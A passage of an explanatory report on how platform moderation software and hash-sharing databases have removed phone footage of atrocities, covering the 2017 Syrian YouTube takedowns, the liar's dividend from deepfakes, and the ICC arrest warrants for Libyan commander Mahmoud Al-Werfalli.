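# Automated Content Removal and Synthetic Media as Threats to Atrocity Evidence

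## How phone footage becomes evidence and how platforms remove it

Atrocity crimes are genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. Since at least the Syrian civil war, people who live through these crimes, and quite often those who commit them, have filmed them on phones and posted the results on commercial services such as YouTube, Facebook and Telegram. Photos, video and audio that witnesses, victims or perpetrators record on personal devices are usually called user-generated evidence once they enter an investigation or trial.

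Four kinds of institution use phone footage as evidence. The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for atrocity crimes when national courts are unwilling or unable to do so. The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states, including claims that a state has broken the Genocide Convention. UN investigative mechanisms, such as those for Syria and Myanmar, collect evidence and build case files for courts to use at trial. Some national courts, including Germany's, try people for crimes committed abroad.

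All of these bodies work at a distance from the events. In the ICC Forum's *The OTP and ICC Can Take Advantage of Open Source Evidence* (2020), Jay Aronson and Enrique Piracés, who have both advised the ICC on technology, write that the court's investigators never reach a crime scene first, may arrive years late, and may find a hostile government in control. Prosecutors used to depend on statements that witnesses gave long afterwards, which defence lawyers could sometimes discredit easily. Phone footage gives them a record from the day itself, if it survives and people believe it.

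### From the phone to the court

Suppose a shopkeeper films the minutes after an air strike on a market. The file on the phone is the best version of the footage that will ever exist. Besides picture and sound, it holds metadata, which is attached data such as the time, place and device of recording. The Engine Room's *Resources for Human Rights Documenters* explains that a time stamp can confirm that a recording dates from when the witness says it does. However, a phone's clock may be wrong, and anyone with the right software can edit the stamp. While the phone holds the only copy, the record is lost if a soldier at a checkpoint takes the phone or if the shopkeeper deletes the clip because carrying it is dangerous.

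Footage may also never leave the area where it was filmed. In *Challenges of Using Digital Evidence for War Crimes Prosecutions* (2024), Jessica Peake of the UCLA School of Law cites a count of 187 internet shutdowns in 35 countries in 2022. Peake adds that power cuts leave phones uncharged, so people record nothing. During the siege of Mariupol that year, Russian shelling knocked out the last cell tower, and Associated Press reporters had to smuggle memory cards out of the city.

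If the shopkeeper does get a connection and posts the clip, the platform compresses the video and usually strips the metadata from the public copy. Anyone who downloads it has a different file from the one on the phone. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, changes if any bit of the file changes, so the two versions have different hashes even when no viewer could tell them apart. The uploader's identity is often lost too, because the shopkeeper posts under a false name or gives the clip to a local news channel. The caption, the comments and neighbouring posts from the same street also help to establish what happened, but each re-upload tends to lose some of this context.

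An open-source investigation is an inquiry based on publicly available information such as social media posts and satellite images. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) regards it as particularly valuable to investigators who cannot reach the scene in time. Finding a relevant clip is hard because users upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute. When investigators find one, they save a copy, compute its cryptographic hash and open a chain of custody, the documented history of who held a piece of evidence and what they did to it. They then use geolocation and chronolocation to establish where and when the footage was recorded from what it shows. For example, a minaret and a row of shop signs may match a satellite image, and the length of a shadow may indicate the hour.

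Authentication means showing that an item is what the party presenting it says it is. The chain of custody for phone footage begins only when it is downloaded from the platform, so an investigator needs the person who filmed it to explain what happened between the phone and the platform. This gap explains the interest in provenance data, which is signed information attached to a file that records where it came from and how it was edited, and in channels that bypass social media. The ICC opened one such channel, a submission site called OTPLink, in May 2023.

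Aronson and Piracés argue that, without agreements with the main platforms, the only way to secure a post for later use is to copy it as soon as possible after it appears. People therefore copy material before anyone knows which case it will serve, and they save too much or too little as a result. Saving too much burdens prosecutors, who may have to review what they hold and disclose it to the defence.

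Admissibility is whether a court will consider an item at all, and weight is how much the item then counts. The ICC's technical protocol for digital material calls for a chronological chain of custody, the identity of the source, and information on the original author and recipient. Uploading a video to a social media platform tends to remove this information. Since the ICC is generally liberal about admitting evidence, the gaps are more likely to reduce a video's weight than to exclude it. Even a good video does not settle a case. Peake points out that a clip will hardly ever show the whole course of a crime, and that it is more often used to corroborate other evidence, lead investigators to witnesses, or connect a perpetrator with a commander.

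### How automated systems remove a video

Whether investigators find the shopkeeper's clip online depends on the platform. In a takedown, a platform removes a post from public view, and it may or may not later erase the post from its servers. Users and governments report posts, but the large platforms use software to find much of what they remove, mainly through classification and hash matching.

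A classifier is a machine-learning system that scores content for likely rule violations. To build one, a company has reviewers decide whether posts break a rule, and which one, then trains a model on thousands of these decisions. At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reviewers' daily work continues to refine the models, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*. When the shopkeeper uploads the clip, the model returns a score. TSPA, the professional association for people who work in moderation, describes such a score as the model's confidence that the item belongs to the class it was trained to detect. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a separate enforcement system that uses the prediction to delete the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, or send it to a human reviewer.

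Whether a clip is removed then depends on the threshold the company sets. If the market clip scores 0.88 for graphic violence, a platform that deletes at 0.85 removes it within seconds, while one that deletes at 0.95 and queues everything above 0.60 sends it to a reviewer. Meta concedes that if the technology is too aggressive, it removes millions of posts that break no rule. In January 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the filters would need "much higher confidence" before a takedown and would concentrate on illegal and high-severity violations (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). Terrorism remained among the priorities, so footage that shows an armed group and its emblems probably gained least from the change.

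It is hard to tell how often a person reviews a video before it is removed. YouTube states that its systems decide without a person only when their confidence is high, and that in most cases they flag the video for a trained reviewer. By contrast, Meta's *How technology detects violations* states that most of the millions of daily removals on Facebook and Instagram happen automatically. Neither company reports separately on war footage.

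YouTube may let a violent video stay up if it has an educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purpose, but according to the company, human reviewers assess that purpose. When software removes a clip at high confidence, a reviewer considers its purpose only if the uploader appeals, and a witness who is dead, in detention or cut off from the internet will not appeal.

Hash matching requires no fresh judgement about the upload. The software checks whether the new file is a copy of something that a company has already classed as forbidden. For this purpose companies use perceptual hashes as well as cryptographic ones, because a perceptual hash stays similar for similar-looking images and so catches a copy that someone has recompressed or slightly altered. The best-known shared collection belongs to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body with 39 member platforms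 at the end of 2025. GIFCT (2026) describes the sequence:

1. Company A finds terrorist or violent extremist content on its own service and computes a hash of it.
2. If the item fits the forum's criteria, the hash goes into the database with labels for the type of content. The video itself and the user's data stay with company A.
3. Someone uploads a file to company B, which computes a hash and checks it against the database.
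4. On a match, company B flags the upload for human review, and if the reviewer confirms the match, company B acts under its own rules.

At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes for roughly 408,000 distinct items, 79,000 of them videos. That is nearly six hashes per item, because files circulate in many versions. The label for a single killing in Udaipur, India, which the attackers filmed and published in 2022, covers 119,764 hashes.

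Adding a hash does not trigger automatic removal elsewhere, as GIFCT stresses. But each member decides how to use the matches, so the human check in step 4 is usual but not required. Meta says its own matching technology acts on anything identical or very close to known violating content, and does not mention a reviewer. Errors in the database would also be hard to spot, because members had given feedback on only about 2 per cent of the hashes, though nearly all of that feedback agreed with the labels.

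Evidence is difficult to moderate when identical footage serves opposite purposes. A militia may post a killing to boast of it, and a human rights group may repost the same clip to identify the killers. The two copies have identical or nearly identical hashes. Meta gives a more innocent example of the problem, a false headline about public health that became accurate after someone changed two words. People easily detect the difference, but software, at least in 2022, did not.

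Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, might do better here because they can take in a caption and a written rule together with the post. They have also begun to replace human reviewers. In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI across its apps and rely less on outside moderation firms, and Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that language models underlie the new tools. Meta considers technology better suited to some tasks, including the repetitive review of graphic content, which includes much atrocity footage. By June, according to a Financial Times report that heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) summarises, language models had taken over half of all human review requests, and Meta planned to reach 90% for some types of content by the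 end of the year. On a platform that has made this change, step 4 above may involve no human at all.

In Meta's internal tests, according to the same report, the models made 13 per cent fewer errors than people and found 10 per cent more violations. Some employees objected that the rollout was too fast and that the models had blocked harmless posts; Meta rejects the criticism. The results Meta itself published in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) concern scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation, so they reveal little about how the models handle footage of a bombed market. Meta promises that people will make the final decision when a user appeals against a disabled account, but it makes no equally specific promise about appeals over a single removed video.

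The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, sees possible gains from using large language models in moderation, including fewer wrongful removals and better coverage of neglected languages. But its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) also raises concerns about bias, invented outputs and whether these models can protect rights in a crisis. In October, the board was still asking for advice on when a case should go to a human.

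### Removed from view, deleted with the account, erased from the servers

When people say that a platform "destroyed" evidence, they may mean several things. After a takedown, the public, including most investigators, can no longer see the post, but the company may still have the file. Two weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, for instance, YouTube announced that it had removed more than 15,000 videos. We can't tell from that figure how many of the videos showed crimes or how many still exist.

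Deleting an account also removes posts that broke no rule. When YouTube terminates a channel, it removes all of the channel's videos, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement*. A local news channel that had posted the market clip among hundreds of others would lose the surrounding record as well.

Platforms usually keep removed content for a set time, called the retention period, and then permanently erase it from their servers. Outsiders know little about these periods. Human Rights Watch, in its 2020 report *Video Unavailable*, could not establish how long companies kept removed posts or whether they ever erased them. Facebook said it preserved content for 90 days after removal if it received a valid request, pending formal legal process. Human Rights Watch knew of cases in which the company had kept material much longer, and a Facebook representative said the limit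 depended on the type of abuse. GIFCT also confirms that its members keep removed originals only for a set period, which differs by company.

GIFCT's members may withdraw a video's hash once they no longer hold the video, but they do not have to. Because nobody can reconstruct a video from its hash, a database may keep flagging copies of a clip after the company that first classified it as forbidden can no longer watch or reassess it.

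Before a platform erases removed content, police in most countries can use a warrant or court order to compel the company to hand it over. Human Rights Watch's *When War Crimes Evidence Disappears* (2022) explains that international investigators have no such power. The organisation and others have therefore called for evidence lockers, secure stores of removed content that may be evidence, closed to the public but open to authorised investigators. As of 2022, the companies had been receptive to the idea but had not built any. After erasure, only copies saved by others remain, including the file on the shopkeeper's phone, if the phone still exists.

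### The liar's dividend

Footage can survive all of this and still fail as evidence if the people it incriminates persuade others that it is fake. Synthetic media, meaning images, video or audio that AI has generated or substantially altered, have made that claim easier to advance. Deceptive examples are commonly called deepfakes. In *Deep Fakes*, the American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Keats Citron (2018) named this advantage the "liar's dividend". Most of the harms they listed arise when people believe a fake, but this one works through denial. A liar might use a fabricated video to contradict a true accusation, at the risk that someone will expose it, or might instead denounce a genuine recording as a deepfake.

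The liar's dividend is the advantage a guilty party gains because the existence of convincing fakes makes it easier to call real evidence fake. *Deep Fakes* argues that it grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about the danger, so warnings against fakes also help people who want to disown real footage. They can benefit even if nobody has forged anything about the event, because the audience only needs to have heard of deepfakes.

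In 2018 this was a forecast. The passage describes a hypothetical culprit who disowns a genuine video, and it doesn't measure how often the tactic succeeds. The article's opening example, however, bears directly on takedowns. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, someone doctored a picture of Emma González, a survivor, so that she seemed to tear up the US Constitution instead of a shooting target. Fact-checkers could expose the forgery quickly, partly because the genuine image was already circulating widely and available at its source. If a platform has taken down the shopkeeper's clip and a government then calls the surviving copies fake, there is no public original to check them against.

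## YouTube and the Syrian war videos

In the summer of 2017, hundreds of thousands of publicly available original videos from Syria disappeared from YouTube. People there had been filming events since protests against President Bashar al-Assad began in 2011. According to *Caught in the Net* (2019), by Al Jaloud, Al Khatib and colleagues, activists from the early uprising recalled that the established media mostly refused such footage, so young people set up their own YouTube channels. YouTube was free, reached viewers everywhere and had editing and translation tools. Some groups could not afford any other storage. The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre, which collects evidence of abuses, warned in *The Responsibility of Technology Companies* (2017) that YouTube often held the only version of a video.

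### How whole channels disappeared

Until 2017 YouTube relied mainly on users and a network of trusted monitors to report videos, which people then reviewed. That March, major companies pulled their advertising because it had run beside extremist videos. In June Google, which owns YouTube, announced four measures against extremist content, including machine learning that would look for such videos without waiting for reports. On 1 August YouTube published the first results in *An update on our commitment to fight terror content online*, reporting that over 75 per cent of the videos it had removed for violent extremism in the previous month had been taken down before any person flagged them.

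The Syrian Archive discovered the removals by accident. Hadi Al Khatib had founded the group in 2014 to preserve footage of crimes by all sides, and it kept copies on its own servers. In a chapter of *The Arab Archive*, Al Khatib writes that in July 2017 the group and two partners were about to publish a report on eight attacks by Syrian or Russian forces on medical facilities. When they checked the report's links to the evidence, they found most of the YouTube videos gone. The uploaders included established news agencies, the Idlib health directorate, and the Violations Documentation Center, a monitoring group that Syrian human rights advocates had set up in 2011.

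Other groups soon reported the same thing. Kayyali and Althaibani's *Vital Human Rights Evidence in Syria is Disappearing from YouTube* reported that the Violations Documentation Center had lost a channel of more than 32,000 videos. The Qasioun News Agency lost its Arabic channel, which held more than 6,000 videos. Airwars, a London organisation that tracks air strikes and their civilian victims, lost about a dozen. Middle East Eye reported in *YouTube AI deletes war crime videos as 'extremist material'* that it had lost several videos, and that the whole account of Orient News, a Syrian opposition outlet, appeared to be gone. Alexa O'Brien, an American journalist, lost footage that had served as evidence at the trial of the whistleblower Chelsea Manning.

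*History of Syria's war at risk as YouTube reins in content* (2017), an Associated Press story in Arab News, reports that Al Khatib's group reviewed around 900 groups and individuals and found that YouTube had closed some 180 channels connected to Syria since June. The Intercept's *YouTube and Facebook Are Removing Evidence of Atrocities* gives 900 closures, probably because the number reviewed was mistaken for the number closed.

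A few wrong classifications could take down a very large collection, because YouTube may close a channel after three violations in three months. Al Khatib obtained the emails YouTube sent to the Shaam News Network, which had been posting since the first protests. The emails listed strikes against three videos for violent or graphic content. Two dated from 2012 and showed adults and children killed in alleged government shelling. By Al Khatib's count, the channel held over 200,000 videos when it went down on 4 November 2017. Two months earlier, the Associated Press had put the number at nearly 400,000.

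YouTube used to issue strikes when someone complained about a video. The new software checked years of old uploads in a few weeks, so channels received many strikes within a single three-month window. The New York Times' *YouTube removes videos showing atrocities in Syria* suggests this as one reason channels vanished without notice. If, for illustration, the software wrongly issues a strike against one harmless video in a thousand, a user with fifty videos will probably never get one, but a channel with 3,000 can expect three as soon as the software scans its old uploads. The most diligent documenters would therefore run the greatest risk.

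YouTube's explanations were not quite consistent. A spokeswoman told Middle East Eye that machines only flagged videos and that trained specialists made every decision. The company told The New York Times that people still reviewed most flagged videos, but that the software might remove some and issue warnings by itself. Another spokesperson told the Associated Press that reviewers got it right "the vast majority of time", and that activists should label their uploads better and supply context. YouTube also suggested that many of the videos might always have broken its rules and that it had only just become aware of them. Some surely had, since the rules restrict graphic footage.

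If people did approve these removals, people made the mistakes, and more reviewers would not by themselves have prevented them. Middle East Eye appealed the removal of a video that appeared to show Egyptian soldiers carrying out extrajudicial killings, but YouTube upheld it after a second review.

### What came back

Al Khatib's group contacted YouTube on behalf of the channels' owners. By mid-September 2017 it had gotten about 20 channels with some 400,000 videos restored, while another 150,000 videos awaited a decision. By March 2021 the number of restored videos had passed 650,000, according to AFP's *Activists in race to save digital trace of Syria war* (2021). Al Khatib's own chapter gives a lower count of over 200,000 videos, along with hundreds of channels.

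These tallies are hard to reconcile. If Shaam's channel held nearly 400,000 videos, its return alone accounts for almost all of the September figure. The same videos may also appear in a tally more than once, because YouTube closed the channel in July, reinstated it, closed it again and reopened it, all before the November closure that Al Khatib describes.

YouTube restored Airwars' videos but limited them to adults. The Violations Documentation Center regained its channel, which it had closed to the public in 2014 after a warning about graphic content, and then decided to stop using YouTube and build its own storage. The restorations show that YouTube did not always erase videos as soon as it took them down. In one case known to Human Rights Watch, YouTube put material back two years after removing it.

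Restoration usually depends on the uploader. Al Khatib notes that many of Syria's citizen reporters had fled their homes or died, and that reaching each one was very difficult. Al-Mutez Billah filmed in Syria until the Islamic State group executed him at 21 for his documentation work. Three years later YouTube's software erased his page, and according to AFP it could not be restored because he was dead. The channel of a media group in the town of Kafr Zita was also still missing when Al Khatib wrote. One of its videos showed the aftermath of an April 2014 chlorine attack that the fact-finding mission of the world's chemical weapons watchdog had also reported. The Syrian Archive had a copy of that video.

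### The same pictures for opposite purposes

A classifier for extremist video learns from examples such as Islamic State clips. Rifles, explosions, corpses and Arabic captions are common in these clips, and just as common in bystanders' films of Islamic State attacks. Sometimes the extremist video and the documentation are the same footage, as when a human rights group reposts a militia's recording.

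Juniper Downs, then YouTube's director of public policy, acknowledged to The Intercept that a clip of a terrorist attack may be news from one uploader and a glorification of violence from another. A model that scores videos mainly on their images has very little information about who posted a clip or why.

Some videos were removed in error even though they contained nothing graphic. Three of the Airwars videos, for example, were aerial recordings of air strikes that the Pentagon had released. Some of Airwars' videos were also on US Central Command's page, where they stayed up. Either the software considered something besides the images, or it had not yet checked the military's page. Outsiders cannot find out which, because the companies have refused to give civil society and governments access to the training data, and as of 2019 no third party had audited the systems.

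According to Al Jaloud and colleagues, no major platform published its error rate either. A single overall rate would not have helped much anyway. Suppose, using invented numbers, that users upload a million videos, of which 10,000 are propaganda and 5,000 document abuses, and that the software removes 95 per cent of the propaganda, 40 per cent of the documentation and 0.1 per cent of everything else.

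| Type of upload (invented numbers) | Uploaded | Removed | Left online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 |
| Documentation | 5,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Everything else | 985,000 | 985 | 984,015 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 12,485 | 987,515 |

The software wrongly removes 2,985 of the 990,000 legitimate uploads, or 0.3 per cent, and makes the right decision on more than 99.6 per cent of all videos. A company could truthfully publish either figure even though the software had removed 40 per cent of the documentation. Documentation accounts for two thirds of the wrongful removals, but the overall rate barely reflects this because only one legitimate upload in 198 is documentation.

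The number of posts a company restores is the closest thing to a real error rate. In the first quarter of 2020, Facebook removed 6.3 million items as terrorist propaganda, according to figures that Human Rights Watch collected. Users appealed against only 180,100 of these removals. Facebook restored 22,900 items after an appeal and 199,200 without one, together about 3.5 per cent of the quarter's removals. As with the invented 0.3 per cent, nobody can tell how much of the restored material, or of the material that stayed down, came from a war zone.

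### The case for removing videos quickly

A platform could spare more documentation by setting a higher threshold for removal, but more propaganda would stay online. Suppose a more cautious setting, also invented, removes only 10 per cent of the documentation but only 80 per cent of the propaganda. An extra 1,500 documentary videos stay online, along with an extra 1,500 propaganda videos. Someone concerned mainly with recruitment and viewers' distress may reasonably reject that trade-off. The trade-off would look better if reviewers who knew the conflict checked the doubtful cases. Al Khatib asked the companies to pay for this kind of review.

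YouTube had reasons to remove extremist videos quickly. It was receiving 400 hours of video a minute in 2017, and extremist groups did use it to publish killings. In September of that year Theresa May, then Britain's prime minister, demanded that companies take extremist content down within two hours, and the EU later moved towards a one-hour deadline. After the first six months of the new system, YouTube's chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, reported that the company had removed over 150,000 videos for violent extremism since June 2017. In the same post, she wrote that algorithms had flagged 98 per cent of the extremist videos it was now removing, and that nearly 70 per cent came down within eight hours. Reviewers were removing nearly five times as many such videos as before. These figures alone do not show how many of the 150,000 videos were evidence of atrocities.

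Critics of the removals accepted part of the case for them. The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre complained of lost evidence, but acknowledged in the same update that the system had significantly reduced the number of videos promoting violence. Human Rights Watch thinks companies are right to act promptly against content that could incite violence or otherwise harm people. Henrik Attorps, a Swedish prosecutor who used YouTube videos to help convict a former Syrian rebel, told The Intercept that takedowns worried him as a prosecutor but left him "a bit relieved" as a citizen.

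Syrians have also objected to the public circulation of such images, on grounds of dignity. Another chapter of *The Arab Archive* reports that the documentary producer Ali Atassi and others think pictures of mutilated bodies belong in organised, non-public archives, not on social media, where the dead become anonymous symbols. Most photographers on the ground saw no alternative to posting, because they saw pictures as the only way to keep the victims from being forgotten.

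All these arguments concern what the public should see. None of them is a reason to erase the file from the company's servers.

### March 2020: fewer reviewers, more removals

On 16 March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic emptied offices, YouTube announced that automated systems would start removing some content without human review. Facebook and Twitter also warned that month of mistaken removals. In the terms of the example above, YouTube lowered the threshold. In a blog post quoted in Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*, the company explained that it could enforce either too little or too much, and that it chose too much.

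YouTube removed more videos between April and June 2020 than in any previous quarter, according to its *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). Removals related to violent extremism and child safety tripled from the previous quarter. YouTube acknowledged that it had "accepted a lower level of accuracy" and removed more harmless content as a result, according to The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*. Appeals of removals roughly doubled.

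Baraa Razzouk, a 21-year-old student journalist, had filmed bombings, protests and the opening of a health centre in Idlib. That June he began to receive automated emails about his videos, and more than a dozen disappeared. He did not use YouTube's appeal process. YouTube restored 17 videos and admitted deleting them in error after a news agency asked about them, as Taipei Times (2020) reported, but few uploaders in Idlib have that kind of help.

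Jeff Deutch, a researcher at the Syrian Archive, said that the rate of takedowns had "roughly doubled" since the beginning of 2020, from 13 to 20 per cent, though that is a rise of about half. The percentages seem to be shares of the group's whole collection, since the 350,000 videos it found missing that May are a fifth of roughly 1.75 million. If so, around 120,000 more videos had disappeared in about five months. The timing fits YouTube's move to automation, but Deutch's comparison starts in January, more than two months before that move, so it may not explain all of the increase.

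### Counting the missing videos

Two organisations have counted the missing posts by checking whether the originals are still online. The Syrian Archive runs a script that checks every original post once a month. It compares the results with its own copies in a project called Lost & Found, which Kayyali (2022), in *Digital Memory, Evidence, and Social Media*, traces back to the 2017 removals. Mnemonic, which has since become the group's parent body, has extended the method to other archives. In April 2020, Human Rights Watch tried every link to a Facebook, Twitter or YouTube post that its reports since 2007 had used to support allegations of abuse. The figures below all appear in its report of that year.

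| Collection | Checked | Items | No longer online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syrian Archive, YouTube videos | June 2020 | 1,748,358 | 361,061 (21%) |
| Syrian Archive, tweets | June 2020 | 1,039,566 | 121,178 (12%) |
| Yemeni Archive, YouTube videos | June 2020 | 444,199 | 61,236 (14%) |
| Yemeni Archive, tweets | June 2020 | 192,998 | 15,860 (8%) |
| Links in Human Rights Watch reports | April 2020 | 5,396 | 619 (11%) |

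By March 2021, almost a quarter of the Syrian Archive's videos were no longer on YouTube, according to AFP. The share had therefore kept rising even though the group had by then got more than 650,000 videos restored. Each of these percentages is a net figure, because restored videos do not count as missing.

The best-known number dates from October 2019, when Al Khatib said that YouTube had removed more than 200,000 videos of bombings by the Syrian government. Columbia Journalism Review's *YouTube takedowns are making it hard to document war crimes* (2019) repeated the claim in those terms. Al Jaloud and colleagues give the underlying count, which is broader. At least 206,077 videos documenting rights violations became unavailable on YouTube between 2011 and May 2019, and 381 of them concerned air strikes on hospitals and other medical facilities.

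The count therefore begins six years before YouTube introduced its machine-learning system. When the UN put the war's dead at about 60,000, YouTube mistakenly closed the channels of the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, according to an AFP report carried by NDTV. The group said this was the second closure in two months. Supporters and opponents of Assad also mass-reported each other's videos, which led to the removal of footage of a 2013 chemical attack near Damascus. *YouTube Is Erasing History* (2019), a New York Times video op-ed by Varjacques and Saewitz, puts the loss from automated removal in 2017 at 10 per cent of the archive, which would be a better measure of the new software's effect.

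A dead link does not show who removed the post. Uploaders sometimes delete videos that have become dangerous to them or that incriminate them. In September 2015 the US-led coalition against the Islamic State group posted footage of an air strike on what it called a car-bomb factory near Mosul. Bassim Razzo, an Iraqi who had lost four members of his family in the strike, recognised his own house and his brother's in the footage. The coalition took the video down in November 2016, after a journalist asked about it, and in January 2017 began removing all its strike videos from YouTube. A monthly check would record such videos only as missing. Human Rights Watch found the error messages on its 619 dead links too vague to distinguish the causes.

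All 361,061 videos that the Syrian Archive counted as missing still exist on its servers, because the group can only notice the absence of a video it has already copied. Public access and the context around each post were lost. A copy also lacks the platform's own records, which were important in the Swedish case against Haisam Omar Sakhanh. He claimed that the seven prisoners he had helped to shoot had first received a lengthy trial. Attorps obtained the exact posting times of battle videos from YouTube, and data on a deleted account of Sakhanh's militia from Facebook. He used them to show that no more than 48 hours had passed between the militia's announcement of its attack and the execution. Sakhanh received a life sentence. Attorps could perhaps have used archived copies of the battle videos, but they would not have proved the timing as well.

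Human Rights Watch was in a weaker position because it had not kept a comprehensive archive of the posts it cited. It sent the dead links to the three companies and asked for access, but they did not grant the request. Some of those 619 items may survive only on a platform's servers, or may no longer exist.

Archives cannot count videos that were removed before anyone saved them. YouTube reported that about half of the videos it removed in the first quarter of 2020 came down before anyone had watched them. The true loss could therefore be larger than the published percentages, and no one outside the companies can estimate by how much. Nick Waters, an investigator at the research group Bellingcat, came close to seeing such a loss. In July 2019 he found an unusually clear video of an air strike in Yemen that had killed at least 55 civilians, according to Amnesty International. The video had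 been online for years, but it was gone when he tried to watch it again the next day. The following year he learned that the Yemeni Archive had saved it.

In January 2014 a man whom The Intercept calls Abdulsalam photographed the aftermath of a barrel bomb that had destroyed a bakery in al-Bab, near Aleppo. He posted the pictures on Facebook in case he lost his equipment. Seven months later Facebook removed them because other users had found them too gory; as far as is known, no algorithm was involved. By then Islamic State fighters had taken the town and his hard drive had burned, so the pictures were lost. Human Rights Watch was investigating a pattern of helicopter attacks on bakeries in the area, and its researcher Ole Solvang, who never saw the photographs, thought such pictures could matter at a trial.

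### The BBC's test with Ukrainian footage

Most of this evidence dates from 2021 or earlier, and YouTube and Meta could reply that they have since made room for war footage. Both allow graphic material in the public interest, though they may restrict it to adults. In 2023 the BBC tested this with videos by Ihor Zakharenko, a former travel journalist who had been recording attacks on Ukrainian civilians since the Russian invasion. In a suburb of Kyiv, he had filmed at least 17 bodies and several burnt-out cars where Russian troops had shot people trying to flee. He wanted to post the videos partly because Russians were calling such scenes fake. Facebook and Instagram quickly took them down.

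According to the BBC's *AI: War crimes evidence erased by social media platforms* (2023), its reporters then uploaded four of his videos to Instagram and YouTube from dummy accounts. Instagram removed three within a minute. YouTube first age-restricted the same three, as its policy provides, then removed them ten minutes later. A second attempt to upload the videos failed. The reporters appealed, arguing that the footage contained evidence of war crimes, but their appeal was rejected.

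Four clips are too few to establish a rate, and a moderation system may find an account with no history more suspicious than an established news channel. But the test covered a stage that the counts leave out. The uploaders were alive, online and able to explain exactly what the footage showed, but this did not change the outcome. Alan Rusbridger, a member of Meta's Oversight Board, told the BBC that the industry had been "overcautious".

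YouTube answered that it is not an archive and that people who document abuses should follow best practice for securing their own material. That advice suits an organisation with servers and staff better than someone like Imad, who owned a pharmacy in Aleppo when a government barrel bomb landed nearby in 2013. Local television crews filmed the scene and posted the footage on YouTube and Facebook. Years later Imad applied for asylum in the European Union, and officials asked him to prove that he had been there. The link he found led to a deleted video, and bombing had destroyed the journalists' own recordings. Mnemonic had three videos of the attack. By 2023 it had saved more than 700,000 images from war zones before they disappeared from social media.

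## The Al-Werfalli warrants: a war crimes case built on Facebook videos

In the summer of 2017, while YouTube's software was closing Syrian channels, ICC judges relied on videos posted online to order the arrest of Mahmoud Al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander. He was an officer in the Al-Saiqa Brigade, an elite unit that fought in Benghazi for General Khalifa Haftar's Libyan National Army. The ICC could act because the UN Security Council had referred the situation in Libya to it in 2011. The prosecutor asked for a warrant on 1 August, and the judges granted it two weeks later. In the *Warrant of Arrest* (2017), they found reasonable grounds to believe that Al-Werfalli was responsible for murdering 33 people in seven incidents.

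### What the 2017 warrant rested on

The judges described every one of the seven incidents from video.

| Video posted | People killed | Al-Werfalli's part, as the judges saw it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June 2016 | 1 | Shoots a hooded man whose arms are raised |
| 20 March 2017 | 3 | Shoots three kneeling, bound men in the head |
| 7 and 8 May 2017 | 1 | Shoots a kneeling man; another man then fires two more shots |
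| About 22 May 2017 | 2 | Sweeps his left hand down; two men fire |
| 9 June 2017 | 4 | Makes the same gesture; five men fire |
| 19 June 2017 | 2 | Speaks to the camera and makes the gesture; two men fire |
| 23 July 2017 | 20 | Reads out a "decree", gives the orders to fire and shoots one man himself |

According to this account, Al-Werfalli shot six people himself and ordered the killing of the other 27. Peake, like many commentators, describes the evidence as videos uploaded to Facebook, but the judges mentioned Facebook only in connection with the June 2016 clip and otherwise referred to social media.

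Besides the videos, the judges relied on witness interviews, the brigade's internal orders, posts by its media centre, and reports by international organisations, campaign groups and research centres. Middle East Eye's *Libyan warlord faces ICC warrant* therefore exaggerates in calling this the first ICC warrant based solely on evidence from social media. BuzzFeed was closer in reporting that images and videos from social media formed the bulk of the evidence.

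The other records documented facts that the videos could not, such as that in April 2017 Al-Werfalli ordered a battalion to take up new positions on instructions from the brigade's commander. This helped to show that he held a real command. Prosecutors also had to link the killings to an armed conflict for them to count as war crimes, and an execution video reveals little about the course of a war.

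The judges also thought Al-Werfalli was unlikely to obey a summons, because the killings were frequent, exceptionally cruel and publicized in videos posted online. They therefore ordered his arrest.

### How the ICC admits and weighs evidence

Article 69(4) of the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, lets the judges rule on the relevance or admissibility of any evidence. Evidence is relevant if it makes a disputed fact more or less likely. Its probative value is how much it helps to prove that fact, which depends largely on its reliability. The judges weigh this value against any prejudice the evidence may cause to a fair trial or to the fair evaluation of a witness's testimony. An execution video is plainly relevant to whether a killing took place, but its probative value falls if nobody can explain where it came from, and it may be prejudicial if the defence cannot check its source.

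Professional judges decide ICC cases without a jury, so they have less need to exclude doubtful evidence. Some trial chambers do not rule on most items when the parties submit them, but weigh everything together when they write the judgment. The court's rules do not require corroboration, so in principle a single video could prove a murder.

The judges need stronger proof at each stage. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is enough for an arrest warrant, but a case goes to trial only on "substantial grounds to believe", and a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Only the prosecution takes part when the judges consider a warrant, so no defence lawyer had challenged any of the Al-Werfalli videos when the warrants were issued.

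In three of the seven incidents, the judges inferred an order from a sweep of Al-Werfalli's hand, made "in a manner that suggests" he was telling the gunmen to go ahead. That was enough for a warrant, but to convict him of ordering those eight murders, trial judges would have had to rule out any other reasonable explanation of the gesture. Testimony from one of the gunmen would have helped far more than a sharper copy of the video.

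### What the videos would still have had to prove

Mehandru and Koenig, in *ICTs, Social Media, & the Future of Human Rights*, warn of three common problems with online material: old footage with a false date or place, staged events, and technical manipulation. They advise investigators to verify both a video's content and its source. The Al-Werfalli videos would have raised difficulties on each point.

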